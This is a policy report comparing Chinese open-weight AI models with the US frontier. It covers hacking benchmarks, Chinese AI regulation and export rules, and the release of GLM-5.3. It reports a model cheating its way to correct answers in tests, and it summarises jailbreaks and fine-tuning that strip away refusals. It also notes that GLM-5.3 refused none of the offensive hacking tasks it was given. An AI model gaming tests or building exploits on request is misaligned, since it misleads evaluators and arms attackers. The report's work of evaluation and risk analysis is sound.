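One test, ExploitBench, uses 41 recent vulnerabilities in the part of Google's Chrome browser that runs JavaScript. The model receives the vulnerable software and the patch that fixes it, and must build the most powerful exploit it can. Kimi K3 scored 32% and GLM-5.2 scored 24%. The leading American models averaged 76.2%, according to ThreatCluster's *Scmp Kimi K3 Cyber Capabilities Assessed*. The most serious outcome is an exploit that lets the attacker run any code on the target. The best models achieved this for an average of 20 of the 41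 vulnerabilities, and Kimi K3 for none.

The other test, "The Last Ones", simulates a 32-step attack on a company network of about 20 machines, which would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, compared with 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the leading American models. It completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts. The simulated network has no defenders and does not penalise an attacker for setting off alarms, so UK AISI and CAISI concluded only that Kimi K3 can attack small, weakly defended networks by itself once someone has given it a way in.

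Moonshot's own results were more favorable. *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (scaling01, 2026) counted 35 benchmarks in the company's announcement. Kimi K3 beat Opus 4.8 on 30 of them and Anthropic's newer Claude Fable 5 on 12. Both sets of results could be accurate, because a model can be close to the frontier in general and still be comparatively weak at hacking.

### Whether the lag in hacking is shrinking

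In July 2026, UK AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* reported that the best open-weight models trailed closed ones by 4 to 7 months, down from 6 to 10 months for models released between January and September 2025.

The lower figure comes from 70 short tasks that test skills such as cryptography and finding vulnerabilities, each attempted five times. GLM-5.2 did about as well on them as the best closed models from four months earlier, and DeepSeek V4 Pro matched one from five months earlier. The higher figure comes from "The Last Ones", where GLM-5.2 got as far as a closed model almost seven months older.

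DeepSeek V4 Pro fits the headline range less well. On the simulated network, it did worse than Anthropic's Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and was not a leading model in hacking even when it came out. Its lag on that test must therefore have been longer than seven months. UK AISI treats its network results as weaker evidence because they come from fewer tests, and says its set-up probably underestimates open-weight models slightly.

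The narrowing may not have lasted. In April 2026 two closed models, Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, showed some of the largest jumps in hacking ability that UK AISI had seen, and the institute said it could not predict from its results whether open-weight models would follow. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* reports that in October the research group Epoch AI placed Z.ai's newer GLM-5.3 where the closed frontier had been 6 to 7 months earlier. Epoch AI uses a different index, so its estimate does not prove that the lag grew again, but it does weaken the case that the lag is steadily shrinking.

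### Estimates of the overall gap

The newest overall estimate of the gap, from 3 December 2026, is also one of the smallest. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, used an index of general capability from the testing company Artificial Analysis. Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind the closed frontier when its weights came out on 4 November. By 3 December the gap had grown to 93 days, because no open-weight model had overtaken Kimi. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind.

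Epoch AI put the average lag of open-weight models at four months between January and May 2026. Its October 2025 estimate was about three months, according to *Open-weight models*. Epoch AI also compared countries and found that Chinese models had trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, with a range of 4 to 14 months. The country comparison covers a longer period and includes Chinese models that are not open.

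A lag in months can be short even when the difference in ability is large, because it measures how long ago a closed model first reached a given score, not how far the leading models have advanced since. In June 2026, *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) found that GLM-5.2 had matched GPT-5.4 after 3.4 months, with an index score of 51. By then the best closed model had reached 60. Epoch AI's four-month lag likewise went with a gap of 8 points, which the frontier would take nearly seven months to cover at the average pace Epoch AI gives, 14 points a year.

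Some analysts express the gap as a percentage, which makes it look even smaller. Bloomberg Intelligence put it at a record low of 6% in June, down from an average of 10% to 15% over the previous year (ChinaTechNews.com, *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%*, 2026). By October, the state-owned newspaper China Daily was reporting about 3% (*China narrowing AI gap with US*, 2026). These percentages are hard to interpret when scores are near the top of the scale. If one model gets 97% of the questions right and another gets 94%, the second is about 3% behind but makes twice as many mistakes.

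In the LessWrong post *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question for pacing*, tilmanr and Schaeffer (2026) dispute whether these numbers are what policymakers need. They argue that people should ask how large the gap would be if American companies slowed down. Chinese developers build partly on American technology, so a lag measured while both sides are racing cannot show how quickly China would advance without a leader to follow.

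### Where the comparisons can mislead

If a benchmark's questions are public, they can end up in a model's training data, and the model may then reproduce memorized answers instead of solving the problems. Researchers call this contamination. *How far behind are open models?* compared results on nine public benchmarks and eight private ones. Open models were 4 to 6 months behind on the public benchmarks and 8 to 10 months behind on the private ones.

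Contamination would produce that pattern, but it probably does not explain all of CAISI's result. CTF-Archive-Diamond is public, and DeepSeek V4 Pro trailed GPT-5.5 by more on that benchmark than on either private one. The tests with large gaps also tend to be harder, while several of the others are so easy for current models that they barely distinguish one model from another.

Private tests also have a drawback, because nobody else can check them. CAISI had not published a full description of PortBench when it used the benchmark to dispute DeepSeek's claims. This matters more because CAISI has a stake in the result, as it did in its 2025 study. In its favour, CAISI chose its benchmarks before it saw the results, and UK AISI also finds that Chinese models are behind in hacking.

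CAISI's estimates also depend on which tests it includes. In the July report, DeepSeek V4 Pro and GLM-5.2 scored within about two percentage points of each other on all seven programming, science and mathematics benchmarks, and GLM-5.2 was somewhat better at hacking. Yet CAISI matched V4 Pro with a model from August 2025 and GLM-5.2 with one from December 2025. The July calculation left out ARC-AGI-2, one of V4 Pro's worst results in May, so at least part of the apparent narrowing of the gap from eight months to six may be due to the change in tests.

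Smaller choices in the test set-up can also affect scores. GLM-5.2 scored 21.4% on ExploitBench in CAISI's own report and 24% in the joint report published the same month. A model can also get the right answer by cheating. *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that the security company Irregular found GLM-5.3 doing this in some of its tests.

A single score also hides differences between skills. CAISI's formula gives each model one ability level and each task one difficulty level, which assumes that a task is equally hard for all models of the same overall ability. CAISI chose this version because it is simple and predicts results well, and the agency calculates hacking ability separately. But even within hacking, the lag differs between short tasks and long attacks, as the UK results show. Epoch AI found open-weight models about seven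 months behind at reasoning about photographs of half-assembled IKEA furniture.

Long tasks may show a larger gap because small weaknesses add up. An agent that gets each step right 98% of the time has about a 52% chance of completing 32 steps without a mistake. At 95% per step, the chance falls to about 19%. This calculation exaggerates the effect because real agents can correct errors. UK AISI also cannot tell whether a model stalled because it lacked the hacking skill for a particular step or because it lost track of the plan.

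For these reasons, the short lags are a reasonable guide to how soon a free model will handle familiar tasks, but the lags of six months or more are probably a better guide to when one could carry out long, autonomous attacks.

### What outside testers cannot see

These estimates cover models that the public can use or download, with a few American exceptions such as Mythos Preview. Raschka notes that laboratories may have reached the same scores earlier with private models. The lag between public releases is therefore a poor measure of the lag between laboratories, and could overstate or understate it.

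Some released models are hard to test as well. Alibaba has offered models such as Qwen3-Max only through its own servers. To test them, CAISI would have to send its questions, including private ones, to a Chinese company that could read and keep them. CAISI also couldn't be sure that the company was giving it the same model as everyone else.

Even with a model's weights, CAISI does not have its training data. It can suspect contamination when a model does much better on public tests than on private ones, but it cannot search the data for the test questions. It also cannot find out how a developer's staff use a model inside the company, how much freedom they give it, or whether anything has gone wrong there. American developers can at least share some of this information under their voluntary agreements.

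CAISI did not query Z.ai's or DeepSeek's own services in its safeguard tests, and it warns that testing through them could give different results, especially for security and safeguards. Z.ai may block requests on its servers that the downloaded model would answer. The results do apply to a criminal who runs GLM-5.2 on a private machine, but they give only a minimum level of risk, because CAISI tested the model as released and the criminal can retrain it to stop refusing.

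## How China regulates the release and export of AI

Chinese regulators can demand much of the information that CAISI lacks, including where a developer got its training data. They use this power mostly to control content on services offered to the public in mainland China. A developer faces far fewer checks on a model that it keeps for its own staff or publishes for users abroad. Export rules announced in October 2026 have begun to add checks on models going abroad.

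### Origins in online censorship

China was regulating algorithms before ChatGPT existed. The Carnegie Endowment (2023), an American think tank, identified three regulations as the most concrete. The first, from 2021, covers algorithms that recommend content to users. The second, from 2022, covers "deep synthesis", meaning computer-generated or computer-altered media. The third, on generative AI, was still a draft at the time. It took effect on 15 August 2023 as the Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services, which White & Case's *AI Watch Global Regulatory Tracker China* calls the country's first specific regulation of such services.

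In a later paper, the Carnegie Endowment (2024) traced the first two regulations to the Communist Party's long-standing worries about what people create and share online. Academics, journalists, mid-level officials and policy staff at technology companies then did much to shape the details. The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) is the lead regulator for chatbots and also polices websites and social media.

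### Before a chatbot can open to the public

The Interim Measures require a security assessment and an algorithm filing for any service that could sway public opinion or mobilise people, which in practice includes general-purpose chatbots. A Chinese company that wants to launch one applies to the CAC's office in its province. Its file contains a security assessment, the user agreement, its instructions to data labellers, a list of blocked keywords and a set of test questions.

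The company may do the assessment itself or hire an outside firm. Officials then question the model through a test account, and the CAC in Beijing makes the final decision. The procedure is called *bei'an*, which means putting something on record, but it works much like a licence because the service cannot open until the CAC accepts the file. An app that runs on a model already on file needs only a simpler registration with the local office. By the end of 2024 the CAC had accepted 302 services, and local offices had registered another 105 apps.

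TC260, the national committee for cybersecurity standards, sets the detailed tests. Developers may not train on a source if more than 5% of it is "illegal and harmful information", CoinGeek reported when the committee first published its rules. The version of February 2024, which became the basis of a national standard in November 2025, lists 31 risks under five headings. The first covers content that violates "core socialist values", such as calls to overthrow the state or split the country. The others cover discrimination, commercial misconduct, violations of personal rights, and answers too unreliable for sensitive uses such as medicine.

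Under the 2024 version, the developer needs a bank of at least 2,000 test questions. Testers draw at least 1,000 of them, and at least 90% of the model's answers must be acceptable. The model must also refuse at least 95% of a sample of questions it should refuse, and no more than 5% of a sample it should answer. The 5% limit stops a developer from passing by training the model to refuse every question about Chinese politics or history.

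A model can pass with up to 100 unacceptable answers in 1,000, which is one reason companies also filter questions and answers on their servers. The published weights don't include those filters, so a foreign user who downloads the model gets the political tendencies it learned in training but not the server's keyword list.

Once the service is running, the company must stop any illegal output it discovers, correct the model and report the matter to the authorities. Since 1 September 2025 it has also had to give AI-generated content both a label that people can see or hear, such as a line of text or a spoken notice, and a label in the file's metadata that identifies the provider. Social media platforms must check for the metadata label. A user can ask for a copy without the visible label but must accept responsibility for it, and the provider must keep a record for at least six months.

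The Interim Measures mostly leave penalties to other laws. Amendments to the Cybersecurity Law, in force since 1 January 2026, raised the maximum fine for failing to stop banned content to 10 million yuan (about $1.4 million) in cases with especially serious consequences. The CAC can also order a company to suspend its service, which would threaten a company the size of ByteDance or Alibaba far more than the fine would.

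### What the launch rules leave out

The Interim Measures exempt companies, universities and research institutes that develop or use generative AI without offering it to the public in mainland China. A laboratory can therefore train a powerful model and let its staff use it as an agent for months before it files anything, and American officials know least about this kind of internal use.

Publishing weights on a foreign website is not in itself providing a service to the Chinese public. Most large developers also run a chatbot in China, so the CAC will usually have examined some version of the model. But the filing covers the chatbot service and gives the CAC no control over what other people do with copies of the weights.

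Beijing has had good reasons not to restrict open-weight models. In August 2026, Graham Webster argued in Tech Policy Press' *Will China Crack Down on Open Weight Models* that they win goodwill, may bring customers to Chinese cloud companies, and undercut expensive American models. But the government is aware of the risks, and the Jamestown Foundation's *Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open Weight Models* reports that it may introduce "tiered governance" for these models.

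### Which rules bind and which advise

| Instrument | Date | Legal force |
|---|---|---|
| Interim Measures on generative AI | In force August 2023 | Binding for services to the public |
| Labelling measures | In force September 2025 | Binding |
| Amended Cybersecurity Law | In force January 2026 | Binding, but its AI article sets no detailed duties |
| AI ethics review measures | Issued April 2026, on trial | Binding, but rests mainly on self-review |
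| Rules on human-like AI | 2026 | Binding for companion services |
| AI Safety Governance Framework | Versions in 2024, 2025 and 2026 | Advisory |
| Announcement No. 48 on technology exports | 16 October 2026 | Registration binding; the new control list is a draft |

Under the new Article 20 of China's amended Cybersecurity Law, the state must support AI innovation and strengthen ethics, risk prevention and supervision. Legal 500's *Topics and Regulatory Trends in China's AI Governance* notes that the article provides a legal basis for later regulations but imposes no detailed compliance duties. The national legislature included AI legislation in its work plans for 2025 and 2026 but has not published an official draft of a general AI law, though several groups of scholars have written their own drafts.

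The AI Safety Governance Framework deals most directly with the risks that worry frontier AI researchers. According to Geopolitechs' *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks*, version 2.0 contained over 30 measures across a model's life cycle, including the ability to roll back to an earlier version during development, checks for vulnerabilities in third-party tools before deployment, and activity logs once the system is running. *AI Safety in China*, a newsletter from the Beijing AI safety organisation Concordia AI, covered version 3.0 in September 2026. Earlier that month, it reported that China's AI regulator had drawn attention to loss of control over AI and the misuse of AI in biology. The framework is voluntary, but Chinese regulators often turn such guidance into standards and later into legal requirements.

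Rules on AI ethics have more legal force but rely heavily on the institutions they govern to enforce them. On 3 April 2026 the industry ministry and nine other agencies issued trial measures that make each institution primarily responsible for reviewing its own work, as Geopolitechs' *China Issues New Rules on AI Ethics Review and Support* explains. A laboratory's own ethics committee would struggle to stop a project that the company's future depends on.

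The strictest new rules of 2026 concern AI companions. AI Safety in China's *China bans AI partners for minors and lays out AI agent threats* reports that the final regulation bans virtual partners for minors and requires parental consent for users under 14, but softens several other requirements from the draft. The same article describes a major standards body's 90-page report on AI agent safety, which identifies 11 threats and proposes eight new standards. In *China's new AI rules*, the lawyer Zhao sees the measures on ethics, agents and human-like AI as a shift from broad principles to more detailed, risk-based rules.

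Zhang (2024), in *The Promise and Perils of China's Regulation of Artificial Intelligence*, argues that the Interim Measures and local AI laws give the Chinese public little protection and mainly serve to signal official support and coordinate the industry. The companion rules suggest that this is no longer quite true. After they came in, some major platforms suspended their role-play characters pending further review, according to IAPP's *Notes from the Asia-Pacific region*. Financial regulators are also drafting guidelines that would make banks and insurers file their external uses of AI models with the CAC.

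### The export proposal of October 2026

On 16 October 2026 China's commerce and science ministries proposed adding 40 technologies to the country's catalogue of banned and restricted technology exports. The proposal, Ministry of Commerce Announcement No. 48 (商务部, 2026), lists 23 AI technologies, covering large models, agents, computing clusters and information processing, and 17 technologies in biomedicine and solar power. It would ban the export of 14 of the 40 technologies and require a licence for the other 26.

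The bans would apply to models that offer services after training on "core data", China's legal category for the data most sensitive to national security. According to Global Times' *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026), they would also apply to high-performance agents designed for critical infrastructure, defence or central government work, and to AI that writes and mutates malicious code. AI that helps people find software vulnerabilities would need a licence.

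荣 (2026), in *跑不了了，中国“AI禁令”震动全球*, an article for the Guangzhou magazine South Reviews by the journalist Rong Zhihui, sets out the thresholds. The core technology of a large model would become restricted if the model meets any one of these conditions:

- training took at least 10²⁶ operations
- the model has at least 2 trillion parameters
- its abilities rank among the top ten in the world

A model trained on "important data", the legal category below core data, would be restricted at any size.

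The compute threshold of 10²⁶ operations is the hardest of the three to reach by accident. Training takes roughly 6 operations per active parameter per token, so a model trained on 20 trillion tokens would need about 830 billion active parameters to pass the threshold. Many of the largest models use only a small part of their weights for each token. A model with 2 trillion parameters that used 50 billion for each token would take about 6 × 10²⁴ operations to train on the same number of tokens. This is 6% of the compute threshold, but the model would still be restricted because of its size.

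Kimi K3, Alibaba's Qwen3.8-Max and Baidu's ERNIE 5.0 each have more than 2 trillion parameters. DeepSeek V4 Pro has 1.6 trillion, but the magazine counts it among the world's top ten. The ranking test is the least predictable because a model could drop out of the top ten when competitors release better ones, and different benchmarks can rank models differently.

Some of the agent thresholds look low for late 2026. One covers systems that can break a job into at least 20 steps, with 80% planning accuracy and a 90% success rate on each step. At 90% per step, an agent that could not correct its mistakes would finish all 20 steps only about 12% of the time. Other thresholds cover systems that coordinate at least 60 agents at once or choose reliably among at least 200 outside tools. The draft also restricts designs for advanced chips and technology for clusters of more than 10,000 AI chips, though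 Chinese companies could still sell finished chips abroad.

### Services, copies and open weights

The proposal distinguishes between using a Chinese model and obtaining a copy of it. According to the commerce ministry's explanation, reported by the state news agency Xinhua in *商务部详解修订《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》* (谢 and 黄, 2026), a foreign customer who uses a restricted model through an app, a website or an API receives no controlled technology. Small versions that run on the customer's own device are also outside the rules. Installing a restricted model on servers abroad counts as an export, though a Chinese company that uses its own overseas cloud could get an automatic licence.

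Technology that is already public, through open-source release or academic papers, would be exempt. The exemption would cover existing copies of Kimi K3 and DeepSeek V4 Pro but not ERNIE 5.0, which Baidu has kept closed. A company that wants to publish the weights of a new restricted model would apply for an automatic licence, which the ministry says it would grant almost immediately. In practice, this would be closer to having to notify the ministry than to a safety review, because the licence would not depend on tests for dangerous abilities. It would still give officials a record of important releases and a procedure they could tighten later.

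Since 16 October, anyone exporting a listed technology has had to register first on the ministry's website, even if the export had already begun. A company must register when it sells the technology to a foreign buyer, licenses it for use abroad or comes under foreign ownership or control, and the ministry can add other cases. Exporters must give the recipient, country, purpose and price on the form. These requirements suit a sale better than a free download, where the developer does not know who the recipients will be.

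Even so, registration already seems to cover open releases. Yuyuan Tantian (玉渊谭天), a social media account affiliated with the state broadcaster, reported in *谭谈：“中国AI禁令”是怎么回事* on 22 October that DeepSeek and MiniMax had registered and then completed open releases and overseas licensing. As ChinaTechNews' *China won’t stop its AI from going global* (2026) pointed out, people abroad were already using DeepSeek, so registration was hardly permission to enter foreign markets. The new rules also did not stop Moonshot from publishing the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro on 4 November.

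The public comment period closed on 15 November. No final catalogue seems to have appeared by early December 2026, so the thresholds are still proposals and the registration duty continues until the ministries adopt one.

### Why Beijing acted

The case of Manus, an AI agent developed in China, helps explain the rule on foreign ownership. The company behind Manus moved its headquarters and core staff to Singapore in the summer of 2025, and Meta agreed that December to buy it for $2 billion to $2.5 billion. Chinese agencies opened an investigation within two weeks and ordered the parties to cancel the deal in April 2026. Manus announced in August that it was independent again. Rong argues that the affair pushed Beijing to decide in advance which technologies count as national assets. A registration rule should alert officials to such a sale before it happens.

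The ministry gives other reasons, saying that criminals or hostile groups could use some of the listed technologies to attack critical systems, and that the changes are routine and target no country. A spokesperson said that the ministries had consulted major companies beforehand and would remove technologies from the catalogue as they became outdated, according to a question-and-answer text reprinted in 华尔街见闻's *两部门：拟禁止、限制出口人工智能、生物医药、光伏三个领域40项技术* (2026). Two lawyers who joined the discussions told Yuyuan Tantian that officials had kept adjusting the AI thresholds as the industry advanced.

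Officials had apparently considered much tougher rules. Gradient Flow's *What We Actually Know About China’s AI Export Controls*, written before the ministries published their proposal, described closed-door talks that had begun in June and involved Alibaba, ByteDance and Zhipu. The options ranged from light registration to keeping the most capable future models inside China. The proposed rules for open weights are near the lighter end of that range. Catherine Thorbecke concludes in The Straits Times' *No, China isn’t killing its open AI (yet)* (2026) that Beijing is leaving the supply of open models alone for now while showing that it could cut off that supply.

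The ministry has promised extra help for technology exports among members of the World AI Cooperation Organization, which China launched in Shanghai in July with 29 founding countries. That preference weakens the contrast Yuyuan Tantian draws between American policy, which it says sorts countries into friends and rivals, and China's proposal, which it says regulates the act of exporting by measurable criteria. Wendy Cutler, a former US trade negotiator, treated the proposal as part of the US-China rivalry and warned that Washington might retaliate, according to China Money Network's *China Proposes New Export Controls on AI Technology* (2026). Leonhard Xu of the consultancy Sinolytics said that export controls do not amount to a ban in most cases.

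### Compared with American rules

| Duty | China | United States | Stricter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approval before release | CAC must accept the file before a public launch in mainland China | No licence; voluntary federal testing | China |
| Political content | Tests, filters and removal of banned content | No general duty | China |
| Catastrophic risk | Mainly advisory | Some states require published safety frameworks | US states |
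| Incident reporting | Serious network incidents within hours; illegal outputs | AI safety incidents within 15 days in California, 72 hours in New York from 2027 | Depends on the incident |
| Independent audit | No general duty for frontier models | Annual in Illinois from 2028 | Illinois, from 2028 |
| State access | Developers must explain data and algorithms to inspectors | Mostly voluntary | China |

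China's stricter approval process offers less protection against dangerous abilities than it may seem to, because the CAC's tests concentrate on forbidden or unreliable answers rather than on skills such as hacking. A model could handle every question about Tiananmen Square as the CAC wishes and still agree to build exploits. GLM-5.2 agreed to build them in CAISI's tests.

The United States has a modest advantage in regulating catastrophic risk. California can punish a large developer that fails to publish a safety framework or breaks its own commitments, but the developer decides most of what the framework contains. China's framework is more detailed in places but carries no penalties. Its advice may also be having uneven results. In May 2026 Concordia AI, which runs its own tests of frontier models, reported that safeguards against misuse were improving while safety against loss of control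 had stagnated.

Chinese and American reporting rules cover different events. Since November 2025, Chinese companies have had to report serious cybersecurity incidents on their networks within four hours, or one hour for critical infrastructure. American state laws allow more time but cover harm caused by the model itself, including some cases in which a developer loses control of it. If a Chinese developer's AI agent deceived its supervisors without damaging the network, the developer might not have to report it to anyone. China also has a standard on emergency response to AI incidents, which AI Safety in China covered in its report on the revised Cybersecurity Law, but such standards are usually recommendations.

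Independent audits are the weakest point in both systems. In China, an outside assessment is optional, and the official review that follows covers the service a company wants to launch. The Illinois audits will not begin for more than a year.

Chinese officials have much stronger rights to information. Under the Interim Measures, inspectors can require a provider to explain the sources, size and types of its training data, how it labelled the data and how its algorithms work. A draft law against online abuse, which the CAC released on 29 July 2026, would add duties to monitor AI content and cooperate with the government, according to Conventus Law. The information inspectors collect goes to Chinese authorities, but no rule obliges them to warn a foreign government about a dangerous model.

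## How Chinese laboratories release models, and what open weights change

Once a developer publishes a model's weights, neither Beijing nor Washington can control who runs it. Chinese companies have nevertheless published many of their best models. In the summer of 2026, one of these models, Z.ai's GLM-5.3, came close to matching a hacking model that Anthropic had thought too dangerous for general release.

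### What a developer gives up

The provider of a closed model can notice from its logs that someone is preparing an attack and give the records to the police, but it has no such logs when someone runs a downloaded model on a private machine. *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (Axios, 2026) raised this problem with GLM-5.2, noting that no provider can detect or ban the people who misuse it.

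Closed models have weak safeguards too. The nonprofit FAR.AI found hundreds of universal jailbreaks, which work across many kinds of harmful request, in xAI's Grok 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro. But the developer of a closed model can patch it, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*, whereas users of an open-weight model can keep the old version even after its developer publishes a safer one.

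They can also remove its safeguards. A model learns to refuse harmful requests through training, and more training can undo this. In 2023 Lermen, Rogers-Smith and Ladish did so with Meta's Llama 2 chat models for less than $200, using one graphics processor. The largest, with 70 billion parameters, then refused only about 1% of harmful requests in two standard tests. GLM-5.3 has more than ten times as many parameters, so retraining it would cost more, but probably very little compared with building such a model.

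Published weights can become more dangerous over time. Z.ai's model card, *GLM-5.3*, says that the model has the same base as GLM-5.2 and that every improvement came from later training. Its score on ExploitBench, the test of exploits against Chrome's JavaScript engine, rose from 24.4% to 54.4%. Other organisations with enough chips and suitable training exercises could attempt something similar with any open model, so a test at release cannot set an upper limit on the model's later capabilities.

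Models are also hard to track once people start altering them. GLM-5.3's page on Hugging Face lists 37 compressed versions and three retrained ones, but the site relies largely on uploaders to declare what they built their models from. A company that puts an altered copy on its own servers under a new name does not have to upload anything, which is why Cursor's customers used a Moonshot model without knowing it.

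Hardware is still a partial obstacle to running open-weight models. GLM-5.3 has 753 billion parameters, which at 8 bits each take up about 753 gigabytes of memory, more than any ordinary computer has. Compression to 4 bits halves that. The smaller GLM-5.3-Flash, with 321 billion parameters, would need about 160 gigabytes at 4 bits, which an expensive workstation can hold.

### Why developers publish anyway

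Releasing weights for free helps a little-known company find users abroad. An American business that would never send its data to Beijing may be willing to run a Chinese model on its own servers. Outside programmers also improve the product at no cost to the developer. *GLM-5.3*, an analysis by the Italian IT company noze, found that compressed copies from one outside group, Unsloth, had been downloaded 74,544 times about a week after the model's release.

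Price is part of the appeal of open models. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, an article in the newsletter The Batch, reports that GLM-5.3 scored 60 on Artificial Analysis's index of general ability at $0.68 per task, while Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 scored 63 at $2.34 per task. Any cloud company may host an open model, subject to its licence, and competition between hosts tends to keep prices low. Z.ai still earns money from its own service, selling coding subscriptions for $18 to $168 a month, so the free weights also serve as advertising.

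Another reason Chinese developers release weights is that they often lack the chips to serve everyone who wants their models. Customers who run the weights elsewhere do not use the developer's chips. In February 2025, DeepSeek stopped selling new API credit for almost three weeks because its servers could not meet demand.

The Chinese state encourages open releases, though it is difficult to say how much difference that makes. China's cabinet wants an open-source AI ecosystem with international influence, and the Beijing Municipal Government's *Z.ai's GLM-5.2 Achieves Major Breakthrough* (2026) promoted the local company's model to foreign readers as one of the world's best open-source systems. This does not prove that officials told Z.ai to publish it. Z.ai also has investors to impress. CAISI notes that the company listed its shares in Hong Kong in January 2026 and planned a second listing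 in Shanghai to raise more money. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, told a Chinese technology publication in 2024 that open source was more a matter of culture than of business and that it helped the company attract talented people.

### Licences with more conditions

Z.ai published GLM-5.2 under the standard MIT licence, which lets anyone use, change and sell the work. It advertised the model as "Pure Open", with no regional limits, according to SemiAnalysis, a semiconductor and AI research firm. GLM-5.3-Flash also has the MIT licence, but the full GLM-5.3 has its own, which follows the MIT text almost word for word and adds one condition. A company that sells other businesses access to the model must first pass a security review by Z.ai if it and its affiliates have revenue of more than $10 billion over twelve months. Z.ai decides what the review involves. Companies of any size are exempt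 if they only build the model into their own products.

In practice, the condition applies to cloud groups such as Amazon, Microsoft and Google. It might lead them to screen their users more carefully, but it also protects Z.ai's hosting business from its largest potential competitors. Moonshot set a milder condition in 2025, when its licence for Kimi K2 required any product with more than 100 million monthly users or $20 million in monthly revenue to display the model's name.

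A licence of this kind gives the developer grounds to sue a company with a known address, but it does not stop a criminal from using files they have already downloaded.

### The release of GLM-5.3

On 14 August 2026 Z.ai announced that GLM-5.3 had become so good at finding and exploiting security flaws that the company would hold back the weights for about two weeks while it finished its security assessments and strengthened the safeguards. Gabriel Wagner of Concordia AI told Baptista and Chen of Reuters that, to his knowledge, this was the first time a Chinese laboratory had publicly given safety as its reason for delaying an open release.

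Z.ai called the model's hacking ability "emergent" and wrote in the model card that it had developed "faster than we expected". But Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* reported that the company had deliberately trained the model to find vulnerabilities by letting it practise in controlled environments. The Batch's article suggests that Z.ai was surprised by how much better the model had also become at turning those flaws into working attacks.

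Z.ai said that one system screens risky requests, another monitors the model while it works, and training teaches the model to reject malicious tasks. Only verified users would get the most sensitive functions. Of these protections, only the training comes with the published weights. Z.ai acknowledged that it could not control how people used or modified the model after publication.

The company presented the release as a service to defenders. "An open world cannot have only open attack surfaces," it wrote. "It must also have an open shield." It offered to scan open-source projects for flaws and launched a scanning service, OpenVuln. Before the announcement, researchers at Tsinghua and Nankai universities and several Chinese security companies helped test the model. *Chinese AI Giant Zhipu Unveils GLM-5.3* (2026) reports that the tests found 2,436 verified vulnerabilities in 269 software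 projects, including some in Android, Windows and macOS that had long gone undetected.

Access during the delay was looser than the announcement might suggest. The Batch and SemiAnalysis listed Z.ai's API and coding subscription as ways to use the model before the weights came out, although *The Powerful Chinese Model Experts Warned About-and Waited for-Is Here* (2026), first published by WIRED, described a limited release to trusted partners. The weights of GLM-5.3-Flash also seem to have appeared before those of the full model. Z.ai published the full weights on 25 August, three days ahead of schedule and eleven days after the warning. By 2 September, people had downloaded the full model 94,403 times and Flash 441,348 times.

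Eleven days is long enough to run many tests and fix some obvious faults, but it gives software makers very little time to repair the flaws that a new hacking model can find. The model card lists results on 16 benchmarks, with detailed notes on how Z.ai ran them, but no results from the safety tests that were the reason for the delay.

### What other testers found

On 17 September CAISI gave the US government's first assessment of GLM-5.3's hacking ability. It called GLM-5.3 the most capable open-weight model for hacking released so far and estimated that it was about four months behind the leading American systems (AsiaOne, *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say*, 2026). Anthropic published its own tests on 29 September, which are described in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026).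 The security company Irregular and Japan's AI Safety Institute followed in October. *中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」、攻撃コードの能力が前モデルの2倍超 IPAのAI安全機関が評価* (日本時事新聞, 2026) covers the Japanese results.

| Tester | Published | What it measured | GLM-5.3 | Comparison |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Z.ai | 14 August | Finding known flaws (CyberGym) | 84.5% | Mythos 5: 83.8% |
| Z.ai | 14 August | Building exploits (ExploitBench) | 54.4% | Mythos 5: 78.0% |
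| Z.ai | 14 August | Exploits within a six-hour budget (ExploitGym, 869 tasks) | 130 | Mythos 5: 247 |
| CAISI | 17 September | Hacking ability | Best open-weight model | About four months behind US leaders |
| Anthropic | 29 September | Working exploits in 410 attempts | 50 | Mythos Preview: 56 |
| Irregular | October | Multi-stage attacks completed at least once | 3 of 13 | GPT-6 Astra: 9 of 10 in a separate, similar test |
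| Japan's AI Safety Institute | 30 October | Exploit development | More than twice its predecessor | None |

Anthropic's result looks more dramatic than Z.ai's partly because Anthropic compared GLM-5.3 with an older model, Mythos Preview, which dates from April 2026. Z.ai compared it with the successor, Mythos 5. By Z.ai's own figures, GLM-5.3 was as good as Mythos 5 at finding flaws but clearly worse at exploiting them. A model that matches an April system in late August is four to five months behind, which fits CAISI's estimate. Epoch AI's index put the lag at six to seven months.

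The difference between 50 and 56 successes is too small to show that Mythos Preview is better. If the attempts were independent, chance would typically move the difference by about ten successes in either direction. Both models failed in more than 85% of attempts, though an attacker can try again.

Z.ai's ExploitGym figures also need some care. Z.ai adjusted the six hours for the speed at which each model produces text, so they are not clock time. It ran the test only on its own model and two Chinese rivals, so the American models' scores come from elsewhere.

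Anthropic competes with Z.ai and has an interest in making free Chinese models look dangerous. But it had little to gain from showing that a free model nearly equalled one it offers only to selected customers. Other testers also support its findings on capability.

The findings on safeguards are more open to dispute. In Anthropic's simulated tests, simple techniques got past GLM-5.3's safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time but never worked on Claude models with safeguards on. Anthropic was judging its own product, and FAR.AI found that a closed model can fail badly too. But Irregular reported that GLM-5.3 refused none of the offensive tasks it was given, so its safeguards are probably as weak as Anthropic found.

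### Whether attackers or defenders gain more

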